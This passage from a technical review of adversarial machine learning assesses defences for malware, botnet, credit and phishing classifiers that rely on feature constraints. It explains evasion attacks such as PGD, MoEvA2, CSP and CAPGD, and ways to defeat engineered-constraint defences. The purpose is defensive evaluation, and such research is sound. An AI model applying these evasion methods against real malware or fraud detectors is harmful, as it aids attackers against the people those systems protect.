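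*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues for generating adversarial malware directly in the problem space, because it is hard to turn changed features back into a working program. Bostani replies that this difficulty matters less to defenders, who only need to know which feature vectors a working program could have, not the program itself. The learned constraints identify these vectors approximately.

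Training on more adversarial examples can make a detector worse at catching unaltered malware. In another experiment, Bostani replaced malware in DREBIN's training data with versions altered by EvadeDroid, an attack that repeatedly queries the detector. Replacing 500 of the about 2,000 malicious apps lowered the share of unaltered malware that DREBIN detected from 80.8% to 78.3%. Replacing 1,769 lowered it to 32.7%, presumably because so little original malware remained. Developers should keep the original samples when they add altered ones.

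### When unrealistic examples are enough

Ordinary PGD is fast and needs no constraints, so a developer would prefer it if it gave the same protection. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared cheap, unrealistic training examples with realistic ones on three tasks. They tested every model against a realistic attack:

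| Task and dataset | Realistic attack | No defence | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text: offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text: news topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic: Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic: Rbot | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
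| Botnet traffic: Virut | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, training on unrealistic examples helped a little. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, while the unrealistic one, DeepWordBug, changes characters, producing misspellings such as "pKorly". Both attacks pushed the model in similar directions, but TextFooler's examples covered a wider range of inputs. Generating four times as many misspelled examples did not close the gap.

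For botnet traffic (from networks of hijacked computers), training on unrealistic examples worked as well as training on realistic ones. None of the PGD attack's examples satisfied the known constraints, while all of FENCE's did, because FENCE updates related features together. But both attacks changed the same feature the most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training against one also protected against the other.

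Using the constraints in training brought no benefit here, and the realistic examples harmed performance on unaltered botnet traffic more than the PGD examples did. On Virut, the undefended model had an 80.0% chance of ranking a random botnet sample as more suspicious than a random normal one. That chance fell to 78.8% after training with PGD and to 71.9% after training with FENCE.

For Windows malware, training on unrealistic examples did not help, and neither did training on examples that satisfied the known constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained the detector on constraint-satisfying examples from MoEvA2, a search-based attack. Robust accuracy was 75.8%, slightly below that of the undefended model. Only AIMED, which edits real program files and runs them to check that they still work, produced useful training examples. MoEvA2 was nearly as slow as AIMED, taking 36 seconds per example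 compared with 45.

The attacks' directions explain the result. The team measured how similarly two attacks moved an input in feature space, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. PGD and FENCE scored between 0.88 and 0.97, while MoEvA2 and AIMED scored 0.39. MoEvA2 changed only features based on how often each byte occurs in the file, which were probably the easiest to change without breaking a constraint. AIMED also changed many features that record which system functions a program imports, and its changes were much larger than MoEvA2's.

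Valid training examples therefore help only if they resemble the attacks the detector will face. This may partly explain why Bostani's constraints worked so well in retraining. The method that generated the constrained vectors and PiAttack both select features by their weights in the linear detector, so they probably change apps in similar ways. An attack that selects changes by other criteria might evade the retrained detector more often.

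Before developers build a constrained attack, they can test whether training needs one by retraining on a few hundred PGD examples and measuring robust accuracy against a small set of realistic ones. If PGD helps as much as it did with the botnets, they don't need constraints for training. If it doesn't help at all, generating more examples probably won't change that, since the Windows detector did no better with 6,000 unrealistic examples than with 1,500.

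### Penalising predictions that break rules

Logical rules can also act as a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that steers training towards models with a desired property. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) applies this to image classifiers that can give a picture several labels at once. Experts supply rules that relate the labels to one another, such as "every cat is an animal" and "no vehicle is an animal".

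The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each label. The rule "every cat is an animal" becomes the penalty

$$f_{\text{cat}}(x)\,\bigl(1 - f_{\text{animal}}(x)\bigr)$$

If the classifier gives a picture 0.9 for cat and 0.2 for animal, the penalty is 0.72. If it gives 0.9 and 0.95, the penalty is 0.045. The total penalty *φ* adds up the rules, each with its own weight, and averages over the pictures. Training then minimises

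$$\text{error on labelled data} \;+\; \lambda\,\varphi$$

where *λ* sets how much the rules count. The penalty does not depend on the correct answer, so it can also use unlabelled pictures. In the experiments, only 30% of the training pictures had labels. When every picture has complete and correct labels, the labels already contain what the rules say.

After training, the system uses the same penalty to screen new pictures, rejecting any whose *φ* exceeds a limit. The team chose the limit to reject about 10% of genuine validation pictures. An attacker who makes the classifier label a motorbike as a cat may not also make it label the motorbike as an animal, and this contradiction reveals the attack.

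The three datasets were ANIMALS, with 33 labels for species and their traits; CIFAR-100, with 100 kinds of object in 20 broader categories; and PASCAL-Part, with 64 labels for objects and their parts. The table gives accuracy on the main labels for two of them. The "outside" attacker doesn't know the rules and builds examples against a substitute model. The "informed" attacker has both the model and the rules, and tries to fool the model while satisfying the rules.

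| Training and deployment | ANIMALS: unaltered | Outside attacker | Informed attacker | CIFAR-100: unaltered | Outside attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 98.6% | 51.2% | 25.6% | 59.4% | 48.4% | 29.0% |
| Penalty in training | 99.1% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 60.0% | 51.6% | 31.4% |
| Rejection only | 92.7% | 88.9% | 39.3% | 57.4% | 55.1% | 31.1% |
| Penalty and rejection | 93.2% | 98.3% | 60.7% | 56.7% | 60.2% | 37.6% |

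The penalty improved both robustness and accuracy on unaltered pictures, although Melacci and colleagues never trained on adversarial examples. Rejection added more robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered ANIMALS pictures by about six points. Accuracy was higher under attack (98.3%) than without one (93.2%) because the team counted a rejected adversarial picture as correct and a rejected unaltered one as an error.

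The rules helped less on CIFAR-100, where they specify little more than which category each object belongs to. Successful attacks often changed the predicted object and its category together, so there was no contradiction to detect. PASCAL-Part has more detailed rules, and both methods generally helped there too, but rejection worked better on networks trained without the penalty.

The team also compared their rejection test with neural rejection, which needs no rules and rejects pictures unlike the training data. On ANIMALS, a network with neural rejection scored 91.0% against the outside attacker and 37.3% against the informed one, close to the results for rule-based rejection alone. It also kept clean accuracy at 98.6%. Rule-based rejection was clearly better under attack only when the network had also been trained with the penalty.

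Learned validity constraints relate input features to each other, not to labels, so adding them to this loss would have no effect on training. Whether a UDP flow has TCP flags, for example, depends only on the flow. The penalty would be the same whatever the classifier's parameters, and its gradient with respect to them would be zero. Feature constraints can affect training only by changing which inputs the model is trained on or how it represents them. An intrusion detector could still use rules about labels in this loss if it predicted several things, such as the type of attack and whether the flow is malicious. Predicting both "probe" and "benign" for the same flow would then incur a penalty.

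### Rebuilding the features from their dependencies

Developers can also use learned dependencies to replace the original features. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024) group features with an optimum-path forest, as in Bostani's other work, and turn each group into one yes-or-no feature. The detector uses only these features. The method requires no adversarial examples for training and rejects no apps.

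A group's new feature is 1 if

$$\sigma\Bigl(\sum_j w_j x_j\Bigr) > \theta, \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where *x*ⱼ is 1 if the app has feature *j*, and *w*ⱼ measures how strongly that feature belongs to the group, using its path score in the forest. The threshold *θ* lies between 0.5 and 1. Since σ always rises with *s*, this is the same as requiring the weighted sum to exceed ln(*θ*/(1 − *θ*)).

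In the five-feature example, the camera permission has a weight of 1, the camera call 0.905 and the audio permission 0.49. With *θ* = 0.75, the sum must exceed 1.10. No single feature reaches that, but any two do. An attacker who adds only the audio permission to an app with no camera features therefore doesn't change the detector's input. Adding a second feature from the group switches the new feature on. A higher threshold makes the new feature harder to switch on but also hides more real differences between apps.

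The team tested a linear DREBIN detector on these new features and compared it with the original detector and with Sec-SVM, an existing defence that spreads the detector's weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They also tested a version that kept only the 500 most influential original features.

| Detector | Clean accuracy | Unaltered malware detected | Robust accuracy, PiAttack | Robust accuracy, EvadeDroid |
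|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DREBIN | 96.7% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 26.8% |
| 500 selected features | 95.5% | 79.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 95.3% | 77.0% | 6.6% | 31.9% |
| Rebuilt features | 95.1% | 77.5% | 13.8% | 87.0% |

Bostani and colleagues report an improvement over Sec-SVM of "up to 55%", which is the 55.1-point difference against EvadeDroid, an attack that could query the detector only ten times per app. PiAttack, which had full access and which the team adapted to the rebuilt features, still succeeded on 86% of the malware. However, it had to add an average of 86 features per app, compared with 38 for Sec-SVM and nine for the original detector. Training on 500 selected features gave poor results, so the gain does not come simply from having fewer features.

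The rebuilt features also made the detector rely less on misleading clues. In the training data, most benign apps request the internet permission and most malware does not, although either kind of app can use it. Adding this permission to malware that lacked it lowered the original detector's accuracy on those samples from 96.4% to 86.3%, but did not affect the detector with rebuilt features.

The rebuilt detector misses 22.5% of unaltered malware, compared with 12.8% for the original, although the team calls the clean performance of the defences similar. Retraining Bostani's linear detector on about 10,000 constrained examples had almost no effect on its clean accuracy and gave far more protection against PiAttack. The two experiments used different training data and feature selection methods, so their figures are not directly comparable, but retraining looks like the better first choice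 for a defender worried about attackers with full access.

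## Adding engineered constraints to the feature set

Simonetto and colleagues defend a classifier by adding yes-or-no features, each computed from two existing ones. The engineered constraint is that each new feature must match the two it came from. Genuine inputs always satisfy this constraint, so it cannot cause a false rejection.

### How the new features work

For a pair of features *x*₁ and *x*₂, the new feature is

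$$e(x) = [x_1 \ge \bar{x}_1] \oplus [x_2 \ge \bar{x}_2]$$

where a bar marks a feature's mean in the training data. Each bracket is 1 if the comparison holds and 0 if it doesn't, and ⊕ means "exclusive or". The new feature is therefore 1 when exactly one of the two features is at or above its mean. This function is flat everywhere except where a feature crosses its mean, and there it jumps. An attack like PGD gets no useful gradient from it, which is why the team chose it.

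Suppose the average loan in the training data is $14,000 and the average income of applicants is $75,000. An applicant who earns $60,000 asks for $10,000, and the classifier rejects the application. The applicant then tries other figures:

| Attempt | Loan amount | Stated income | Correct value of *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | $10,000 (below mean) | $60,000 (below mean) | 0 |
| Small exaggeration | $10,000 (below mean) | $74,000 (below mean) | 0 |
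| Larger exaggeration | $10,000 (below mean) | $80,000 (above mean) | 1 |
| Larger exaggeration and larger loan | $15,000 (above mean) | $80,000 (above mean) | 0 |

The second attempt avoids the new constraint by staying below the mean. The third breaks it if the feature vector still has *e* = 0. Setting *e* to 1 satisfies the constraint, but the classifier also uses *e*, so its decision may change. The fourth attempt brings *e* back to 0 by raising the loan amount as well. At 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment must then rise from $332.14 to $498.21 to satisfy the ordinary loan formula.

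The team built new features only from pairs of important features that an attacker can change. They ranked importance by approximate Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's output. To keep the number of pairs manageable, they used a formula whose natural reading is to take the largest number of features *m* that satisfies

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2} < \frac{N}{4}$$

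where *N* is the total number of features. The last two columns below follow from this reading:

| Dataset | Size | Features | Known relationships | Features paired | New features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (LCLD) | 1,220,092 loans | 47 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Botnet (CTU-13) | 198,128 traffic records | 756 | 360 | 19 | 171 |
| Windows malware | 17,584 programs | 24,222 | 7 | 110 | 5,995 |
| Phishing URLs | 11,430 web addresses | 63 | 14 | 6 | 15 |

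The team trained neural networks on the credit and botnet data. They also trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on all four datasets.

### C-PGD and MoEvA2

Simonetto and colleagues developed two attacks that could satisfy the known relationships. Both use a penalty for each constraint, which is zero if an input satisfies the constraint and otherwise measures how badly the input breaks it. For example, a hostname cannot be longer than the web address that contains it, so an altered vector with a hostname of 40 characters in an address of 30 has a penalty of 10. If a constraint requires two quantities to be equal, the penalty is the absolute difference between them.

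The first attack, C-PGD (constrained projected gradient descent), subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD tries to raise:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\left[L(f(x+\delta), y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}_i(x+\delta)\right]$$

Each attack step aims both to fool the classifier and to satisfy the constraints. Some penalties are unsuitable for gradient-based optimization, so a separate function repairs the features involved.

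The second attack, MoEvA2 (multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack), is a genetic search:

1. Start with many copies of the original input, which satisfies every constraint.
2. Create new candidates by combining parts of existing ones and randomly changing features that the attacker controls.
3. Score each candidate on the probability that the model assigns to the malicious class, the distance from the original and the total penalty.
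4. Keep the candidates that offer the best trade-offs between these scores, and repeat for a set number of generations.

MoEvA2 needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients, so it also works on random forests. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the state of the art for search-based attacks under domain constraints.

The team scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and limited the Euclidean distance between original and altered inputs to 0.2 on the credit, malware and phishing data and 4 on the botnet data. They ran MoEvA2 for 100 generations on all but the botnet data, where they used 1,000 because its success rate after 100 was only 12.92%.

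An altered input is valid here if it satisfies the constraints and stays within the budget. An attack succeeded only if a valid input fooled the model. The table gives the results on undefended neural networks, as percentages of the original inputs.

| Attack | Credit: valid | Credit: fools model | Credit: success | Botnet: valid | Botnet: fools model | Botnet: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
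| PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then a solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

PGD fooled the botnet detector every time, but none of its inputs were valid. After a solver repaired them, all were valid, but the detector caught every one. C-PGD also failed on the botnet data. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 constraints, whose penalties can pull the gradient in conflicting directions. A defender who tested only with gradient attacks would have concluded that the detector was completely robust, although MoEvA2 could evade it with every sample.

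### Results with the defence

The next table shows MoEvA2's success rate against each model, where lower is better for the defender. "Retraining" means adversarial retraining on MoEvA2's valid examples.

| Model | No defence | Engineered constraints | Retraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, credit | 97.48% | 80.43% | 82.00% | 77.23% |
| Neural network, botnet | 100% | 0% | 0.8% | not tested |
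| Random forest, credit | 41.51% | 19.73% | 3.90% | 0.77% |
| Random forest, botnet | 5.41% | 6.63% | 4.67% | 4.67% |
| Random forest, malware | 39.30% | 28.52% | 37.69% | 28.98% |
| Random forest, phishing | 31.89% | 20.99% | 22.14% | 15.94% |

The engineered constraints stopped every attack on the botnet neural network, but four in five attacks on the credit neural network still succeeded. Attacks on the botnet random forest succeeded slightly more often than before. That test used only about 390 samples, so the increase amounts to about five more successful attacks and could be due to chance.

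Simonetto and colleagues say the new defence is as effective as adversarial retraining. The two are close on most of these models, but retraining was far better on the credit random forest, and the engineered constraints were clearly better on the malware random forest. The test of retraining was also harder, because the attacker's budget was four times the budget used to generate the training examples. Retraining the credit network used about 94,000 examples, and with about a third as many, the attack succeeded 85.20% of the time.

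Combining the defences helped most on the phishing data and the two credit models. On the malware data, the combination did no better than the engineered constraints alone. The credit network's 77.23% appears as 77.43% in one of the paper's tables, a difference too small to matter.

The team also reports that performance on unaltered inputs stayed similar, but gives no figures. This is plausible because the classifier could already derive the information in the new features from the old ones. But a defender who adds nearly 6,000 features to a malware detector should measure clean accuracy before and after.

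### What the constraint rules out

Like any true constraint, an engineered constraint blocks nothing when the defender, here a lender, computes the features itself. If *f*′ is the classifier trained with the added features, the whole system computes

$$g(x) = f'(x,\, e(x))$$

which depends only on the original features *x*. An attacker needs a valid *x* that *g* labels wrongly, and can choose from exactly the same valid inputs as before. The engineered constraint forbids only vectors in which *e* does not match *x*, and no such vectors existed until the defender added *e*.

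Unlike the validity constraints discussed so far, an engineered constraint does not restrict which applications are possible. The loan formula rules out a contradictory application whether or not the lender computes any further features.

The defence can still improve robustness, because training with the new features makes *g* a different model from the original classifier, and it may be harder to fool. For instance, the jumps in *e* could lead *g* to rely less on a feature that attackers exploit. The defence could also reduce robustness, since crossing a mean changes several of *g*'s inputs at once, and an attacker may find a crossing that helps the attack.

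If attackers can submit complete feature vectors, including *e*, a mismatch between *e* and the other features does reveal tampering. The new feature then works like a checksum, a number computed from a message to detect errors. It catches careless changes, but an attacker who knows the formula can compute the right value of *e* for an altered vector.

Keeping the formula secret might help in that setting. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, point out that credit-scoring systems often compute features that applicants don't know about. They found that attackers who built their examples on a substitute model, without knowing the constraints, never succeeded. However, they counted every invalid example as a failure. When the lender computes the secret features, an attacker's application can't become invalid because the attacker doesn't know them. Not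 knowing them only makes the substitute model less like the real one, and an attacker who can query the real system can learn from its outputs.

Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest extending the idea with features computed by complicated arithmetic functions that denial constraints cannot express, so that attackers who mine constraints from data would miss them. This could defeat an attacker who has to submit those features and doesn't know how to compute them. When the defender computes them, the extension has the same limitation as the original idea.

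### Real robustness or a harder search

In the experiments, the attacker knew the new features and their constraints, so secrecy does not explain the results. But MoEvA2 had to search for the correct values for the new features because it has no step that recomputes a feature after changing the ones it depends on.

On the botnet data, that makes the search much harder. If 19 features form all possible pairs, each one belongs to 18 pairs, so moving a single feature across its mean reverses 18 new features. A candidate that changes the original feature but misses some of the 18 breaks the constraints. Random changes are unlikely to get all 18 right, which could explain much of the drop from 100% to 0%. An attacker could instead recompute them with a few lines of code.

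The perturbation budget may have made the task harder still. The paper leaves open whether the distance includes the new features. If it does, reversing 18 of them adds a distance of at least

$$\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$$

which already exceeds the botnet budget of 4. No altered input could then move one paired feature across its mean and stay within the budget. On the credit data, one crossing would reverse four new features and add a distance of 2, ten times the budget. Such a limit would exist only in the experiment. A person who sends real traffic or fills in a real application has no reason to care how far a computed feature moves.

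The number of generations is the clearest evidence of a harder search. Simonetto and colleagues report that MoEvA2 reached 84% success on the undefended credit network after 12 generations and needed 100 on the defended ones. They call this a tenfold rise, but it is closer to eightfold. TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022), which quotes co-author Maxime Cordy, makes the stronger claim that MoEvA2 can regain its earlier success with ten times more generations. The measured rates do not support that, because success after 100 generations was 80.43%, well below the original 97.48%.

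Slowing an attack still helps a defender who limits queries, because the attacker needs a query to test each candidate. A lender might also notice thousands of near-identical applications. Adversarial retraining slowed MoEvA2 in a similar way, so a slower attack doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective. The team also reports that the success rate levelled off at a lower value under both defences. This could reflect real robustness, but the success rate also levels off when the search gets stuck, and the engineered constraints create many places where that can happen.

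Later work by the same group shows how an attacker could avoid the problem. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) presents CAPGD, a gradient attack with a repair step that recomputes any feature defined by an equation from the others, as engineered features are. C-PGD also had a repair function, but it applied the perturbation budget afterwards, which can undo a repair, whereas CAPGD repairs features after applying the budget.

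On the credit data, repairing after every step lowered the robust accuracy of all five neural network designs by 3.9 to 24.1 percentage points. The 2023 study also found that gradient attacks with repair always satisfied the five equality constraints it checked in this data. MoEvA2's examples satisfied one of these constraints only 32% of the time and another only 8%. An attacker can therefore satisfy equalities more easily by computing the required values than by searching for them at random.

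The group did not test CAPGD against the engineered constraints, so how far it would restore the attack's success is unknown. Repair makes an example valid, but the recomputed value of *e* may push the model back towards the correct label. An attacker can anticipate this by replacing each jump with a steep but smooth curve while computing the gradient. If *a* and *b* are smooth versions of the two comparisons, each between 0 and 1, then

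$$e \approx a + b - 2ab$$

This formula gives the exact value when *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, and a usable gradient in between. The attacker would use the formula to choose a direction, then use the true *e* to check the result.

A defender can test which of the two explanations is right by running MoEvA2 on the original features alone, recomputing the new features for every candidate and excluding them from the distance calculation. If the attack's success rate on the credit network returns to about 97%, the defence only made the search harder, but if it stays near 80%, the new model is more robust against this attack. A quicker first check is to compute the new features for the examples that fooled the undefended network and submit those examples to the defended one.

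*Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024), the doctoral dissertation that reprints the study, concedes that adaptive attacks could breach the engineered constraints. A later chapter describes methods based on adversarial training as the only reliable defence against evasion so far. Until someone runs the recomputing attack, a defender should treat the 0% on the botnet network as a result about MoEvA2 only, and should not replace adversarial training with engineered constraints.

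## Calculating the accuracy gain, and what the reported 34% means

Sheatsley and colleagues report that enforcing learned constraints restored up to 34% of a phishing classifier's accuracy under attack. Most of that gain, and probably all of it, comes from a scoring rule that counts an adversarial example as correctly classified if a solver fails to make it valid. The figure also leaves out legitimate inputs that the filter wrongly rejects. In use, a filter raises accuracy only if attacks make up a large enough share of the inputs, and a short formula gives that threshold.

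### Two small networks, with every test input under attack

The experiment used two small neural networks with no other defence:

| | NSL-KDD (network intrusion) | Phishing (web pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 5: ordinary traffic and four kinds of attack | 2: phishing and legitimate |
| Features after reduction | 11 | 10 |
| Neurons in the hidden layers | 60 and 32 | 20 |
| Clean accuracy | 70% | above 94% |
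| Clauses in the theory, at *k* = 1 | 5,330 | 1,995 |

The attacker has full access to the classifier and alters every input in the test set, including ordinary flows and legitimate pages. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. Robust accuracy is therefore measured on both phishing pages disguised as legitimate ones and legitimate pages altered to look like phishing, which few real attackers would produce. About half the pages in the phishing dataset are legitimate, so the results do not show what share of disguised phishing pages the classifier would catch.

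Each step of PGD moved the continuous features by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack ran for up to 35 steps, so a feature could move by as much as 0.35. Yes-or-no and categorical features, such as whether a flow uses TCP, switched from one value to another because they have no values in between. The DPLL solver then tried to repair each invalid example by changing at most two features, and the team checked whether the network still mislabelled the result.

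In preliminary tests, Sheatsley and colleagues instead enforced the constraints at every step. In some cases the valid inputs then formed small islands around the original, and the attack could not leave its island. Repairing the input once at the end lets an attack cross the gaps between islands. But PGD computes its direction without using the constraints, and the solver repairs the input without using the classifier, so neither searches for an input that is both valid and mislabelled.

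After ten steps, nearly 60% of PGD's examples were invalid. With more steps, the share was at least 60% on both datasets and peaked at 82%. Ben-Tov and colleagues restate the phishing results for comparison with their own and give the invalid share on that dataset as 75%, so the 82% probably comes from the intrusion data.

### An attack that changes one feature at a time

PGD changes many features at once. For comparison, Sheatsley and colleagues built an attack they call the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), which changes only one feature per step. It adapts an older attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, in which the attacker had to decide beforehand whether to raise features or lower them. CSP uses whichever direction helps more. It works as follows:

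1. Compute the Jacobian *J*, a table in which the entry *J*ⱼ,ᵢ is the rate at which the network's output for class *j* rises as feature *i* rises.
2. Give each feature a score *S*ᵢ for how much it would help to push the input towards a target class *t*.
3. Change only the feature with the largest score, ignoring signs. Raise it if its score is positive and lower it if the score is negative.
4. Repeat for the chosen number of steps, then repair the result with the solver.

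The score is

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } J_{t,i} \text{ and } \sum_{j \neq t} J_{j,i} \text{ have the same sign} \\[4pt] J_{t,i}\,\Bigl|\sum_{j \neq t} J_{j,i}\Bigr| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature scores zero if raising it would favor both the target class and the other classes. An attacker who will accept any wrong label sets *t* to the correct class and reverses the signs in *J*, so the attack pushes the input away from that class.

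Suppose a slightly longer web address raises the network's output for "phishing" at a rate of 0.6 and lowers its output for "legitimate" at the same rate. A larger share of links to other sites has the same effects at a rate of 0.3. To disguise a phishing page, the attacker reverses the signs and gets a score of −0.36 for the address and −0.09 for the links. CSP shortens the address by one step and leaves the links unchanged, whereas PGD would reduce both.

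If the network's outputs are probabilities that add up to one, the other classes' total probability falls by as much as the target's rises. The score is then the square of the target's rate of change, with the sign of that rate, so CSP changes the feature with the steepest gradient.

CSP also changes the input much less than PGD in the same number of steps. With ten continuous features, 35 steps of PGD can move each feature by 0.35, for a total of 3.5, while 35 steps of CSP can move the input by a total of 0.35. Comparing them at equal numbers of steps therefore lets PGD change the input up to ten times as much, with ten times as many chances to break a constraint.

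### Why the solver could repair CSP's examples

After ten steps, at most 10% of CSP's examples broke a constraint. The solver repaired nearly all of these, but about 40% of PGD's examples on the phishing data remained invalid. Both differences follow from the form of the clauses. An input breaks a *k* = 1 clause only if it differs from the clause's list of values in every position, so an attack that changes *j* features can break only clauses that the original input matched in at most *j* positions.

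As an example, take a theory with two clauses about web pages:

- The address is short, or it has few digits, or the links are mostly internal.
- The address is of medium length, or it has few digits, or the links are mixed.

| Page | First clause | Second clause |
|---|---|---|
| Original: short address, few digits, internal links | satisfied | satisfied |
| One feature changed: long address, few digits, internal links | satisfied | satisfied |
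| All three changed: long address, many digits, external links | broken | broken |

Suppose the solver may change only one feature of the last page. If that feature is the address, no repair exists, because one clause requires a short address and the other a medium one. If it is the number of digits, changing it back to few satisfies both clauses. With 1,995 clauses and two free features, the solver must find two values so that every broken clause lists at least one of them. The more clauses an attack breaks, the less likely such a pair is to exist.

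If the attack has changed only one or two features and the solver frees those same features, a repair must exist, since the original values satisfy every clause. The solver should often free the right ones, because it frees the features whose values satisfy the fewest clauses, and altered values are often unusual. After PGD has changed all ten features, restoring any two of them may not be enough.

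The two-feature limit thus favours CSP by design. A solver with more freedom would repair more of PGD's examples, though it might also undo more of the changes that fooled the classifier. The 40% depends on the attack, the clauses and the solver's limit, so it is not the share of attacks that constraints will stop in general.

### What the 34% is a percentage of

Sheatsley and colleagues describe the result both as an increase in accuracy "by up to 34%" and as accuracy that the constraints "restored". *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues, 2022), a poster from co-author Patrick McDaniel's research centre, also uses "restored". These wordings allow at least four readings, and neither includes the number of attack steps.

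The accuracy after enforcement helps to separate the readings. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues' restatement, 60% of the projected PGD examples on the phishing data satisfied the constraints and fooled the classifier. Under the scoring rule, the remaining 40% count as correctly classified, so robust accuracy was about 40%. Working back from there gives the accuracy before enforcement:

| Reading of "34%" | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
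|---|---|---|---|
| 34 percentage points | 6% | 40% | 34 points |
| 34% of the clean accuracy of 94% | 8% | 40% | 32 points |
| 34% of the accuracy that the attack had removed | 12% | 40% | 28 points |
| 34% more than the accuracy under attack | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

The reported 34% most naturally means 34 percentage points. The paper plots accuracy from 0 to 1 with and without the constraints, and the gap between the two curves is measured in percentage points. An accuracy of 6% before enforcement is also plausible for an undefended network when the attacker knows its parameters and can change each feature by up to a third of its range.

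The attack was probably strong. In the restated figures for the phishing data, 75% of PGD's examples were invalid before repair, whereas the share was still below 60% after ten steps. If the 34% gain and the restated figures describe the same point, the attack had run for more than ten steps and could have moved a continuous feature by between 0.11 and 0.35. "Up to" also means that 34% was the largest gain in the experiment, so the gain was smaller at most other attack strengths and on the intrusion data.

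### How the scoring rule produces the gain

Take 100 PGD examples on the phishing data. Before repair, 25 of them satisfied the constraints. Afterwards 60 did, and all 60 fooled the classifier. The solver could not repair the other 40, and the accuracy depends entirely on what one does with them:

| Treatment of the 40 unrepaired examples | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them all as correctly classified, as Sheatsley and colleagues did | 40% |
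| Use the classifier's own labels | between 0% and 6% |
| Leave them out | 0% of the 60 valid examples |

If the 34% means percentage points, the classifier labelled only six of the 100 examples correctly before enforcement, which gives the 6% in the second row. It had therefore mislabelled at least 34 of the 40 unrepaired examples. The scoring rule then counted these as correct, which accounts for the whole gain. The classifier mislabelled all 60 repaired examples, so repair either had no effect or helped the attacker slightly. The same argument works for the other three readings, because in each the accuracy after enforcement equals the share of unrepaired examples. The restated figures are round numbers, so they could hide a small effect of repair.

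The rule counts the classifier as correct whenever one particular repair procedure fails. This is defensible if attackers submit feature vectors directly and a filter rejects everything invalid, because an attacker who cannot repair an example has then failed with that example. But the attacker could still run fewer steps, or let the solver change three features instead of two, and submit the result.

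On the intrusion data, the rule makes a stronger attack look weaker. Sheatsley and colleagues found that running PGD for many steps produced more examples that the solver could not repair, which increased the model's accuracy. A larger step budget includes everything a smaller one allows, so a competent attacker can never do worse with more steps. When measured robust accuracy rises with the budget, the cause is a flaw in the attack. A fairer score would count an input as successfully attacked if any number of steps up to the limit gave a valid example that fooled the classifier.

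There is some evidence that repair itself can defeat an attack. When PGD had run for only a few steps, the solver repaired most examples, and the classifier then labelled many of them correctly. Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran their own version of this attack on the phishing data, because the original code was not public. After repair, 89.4% of the examples satisfied the constraints, but only 32.4% also fooled the classifier. Under the same scoring rule, the robust accuracy is 67.6%:

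| Projected PGD on the phishing data | Valid, and fools the classifier | Valid, and labelled correctly | Still invalid | Robust accuracy under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheatsley and colleagues' result, as restated | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues' version | 32.4% | 57.0% | 10.6% | 67.6% |

In the second run, most of the classifier's score came from correct labels, either because the repair undid the attack or because the attack had never fooled the classifier on those pages. The source of the accuracy differed between the two runs, although both used nominally the same attack on the same dataset, with different ranges for the continuous features. Reports of this kind of gain should therefore give the three shares separately.

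The solver repaired practically all of CSP's examples, and 60% of them fooled the classifier, so robust accuracy under projected CSP was about 40%. The figure for PGD is the same, but with CSP the classifier actually labelled 40% of the examples correctly. Only 20% of CSP's examples broke a constraint before repair, and repair doesn't change valid examples, so enforcement raised accuracy by at most 20 points. The classifier must therefore have labelled at least 20% of CSP's examples correctly without any constraints.

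All these figures are for an attacker who repairs invalid examples before submitting them. A filter that rejects invalid inputs would do much better against an attacker who ignores the constraints. It would stop the 75 in every 100 PGD examples that are invalid, giving a robust accuracy of at least 75% against PGD and, by the same calculation, at least 20% against CSP. The reported 34% therefore understates how well the filter works against attackers who ignore the constraints, and overstates how well it works against those who search more persistently for a valid example.

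### No false rejections and no gain on unaltered inputs

The theories in this experiment came from the full datasets, including the test inputs, so clean accuracy is the same with or without them. The experiment therefore shows no gain in clean accuracy and could not have shown a loss.

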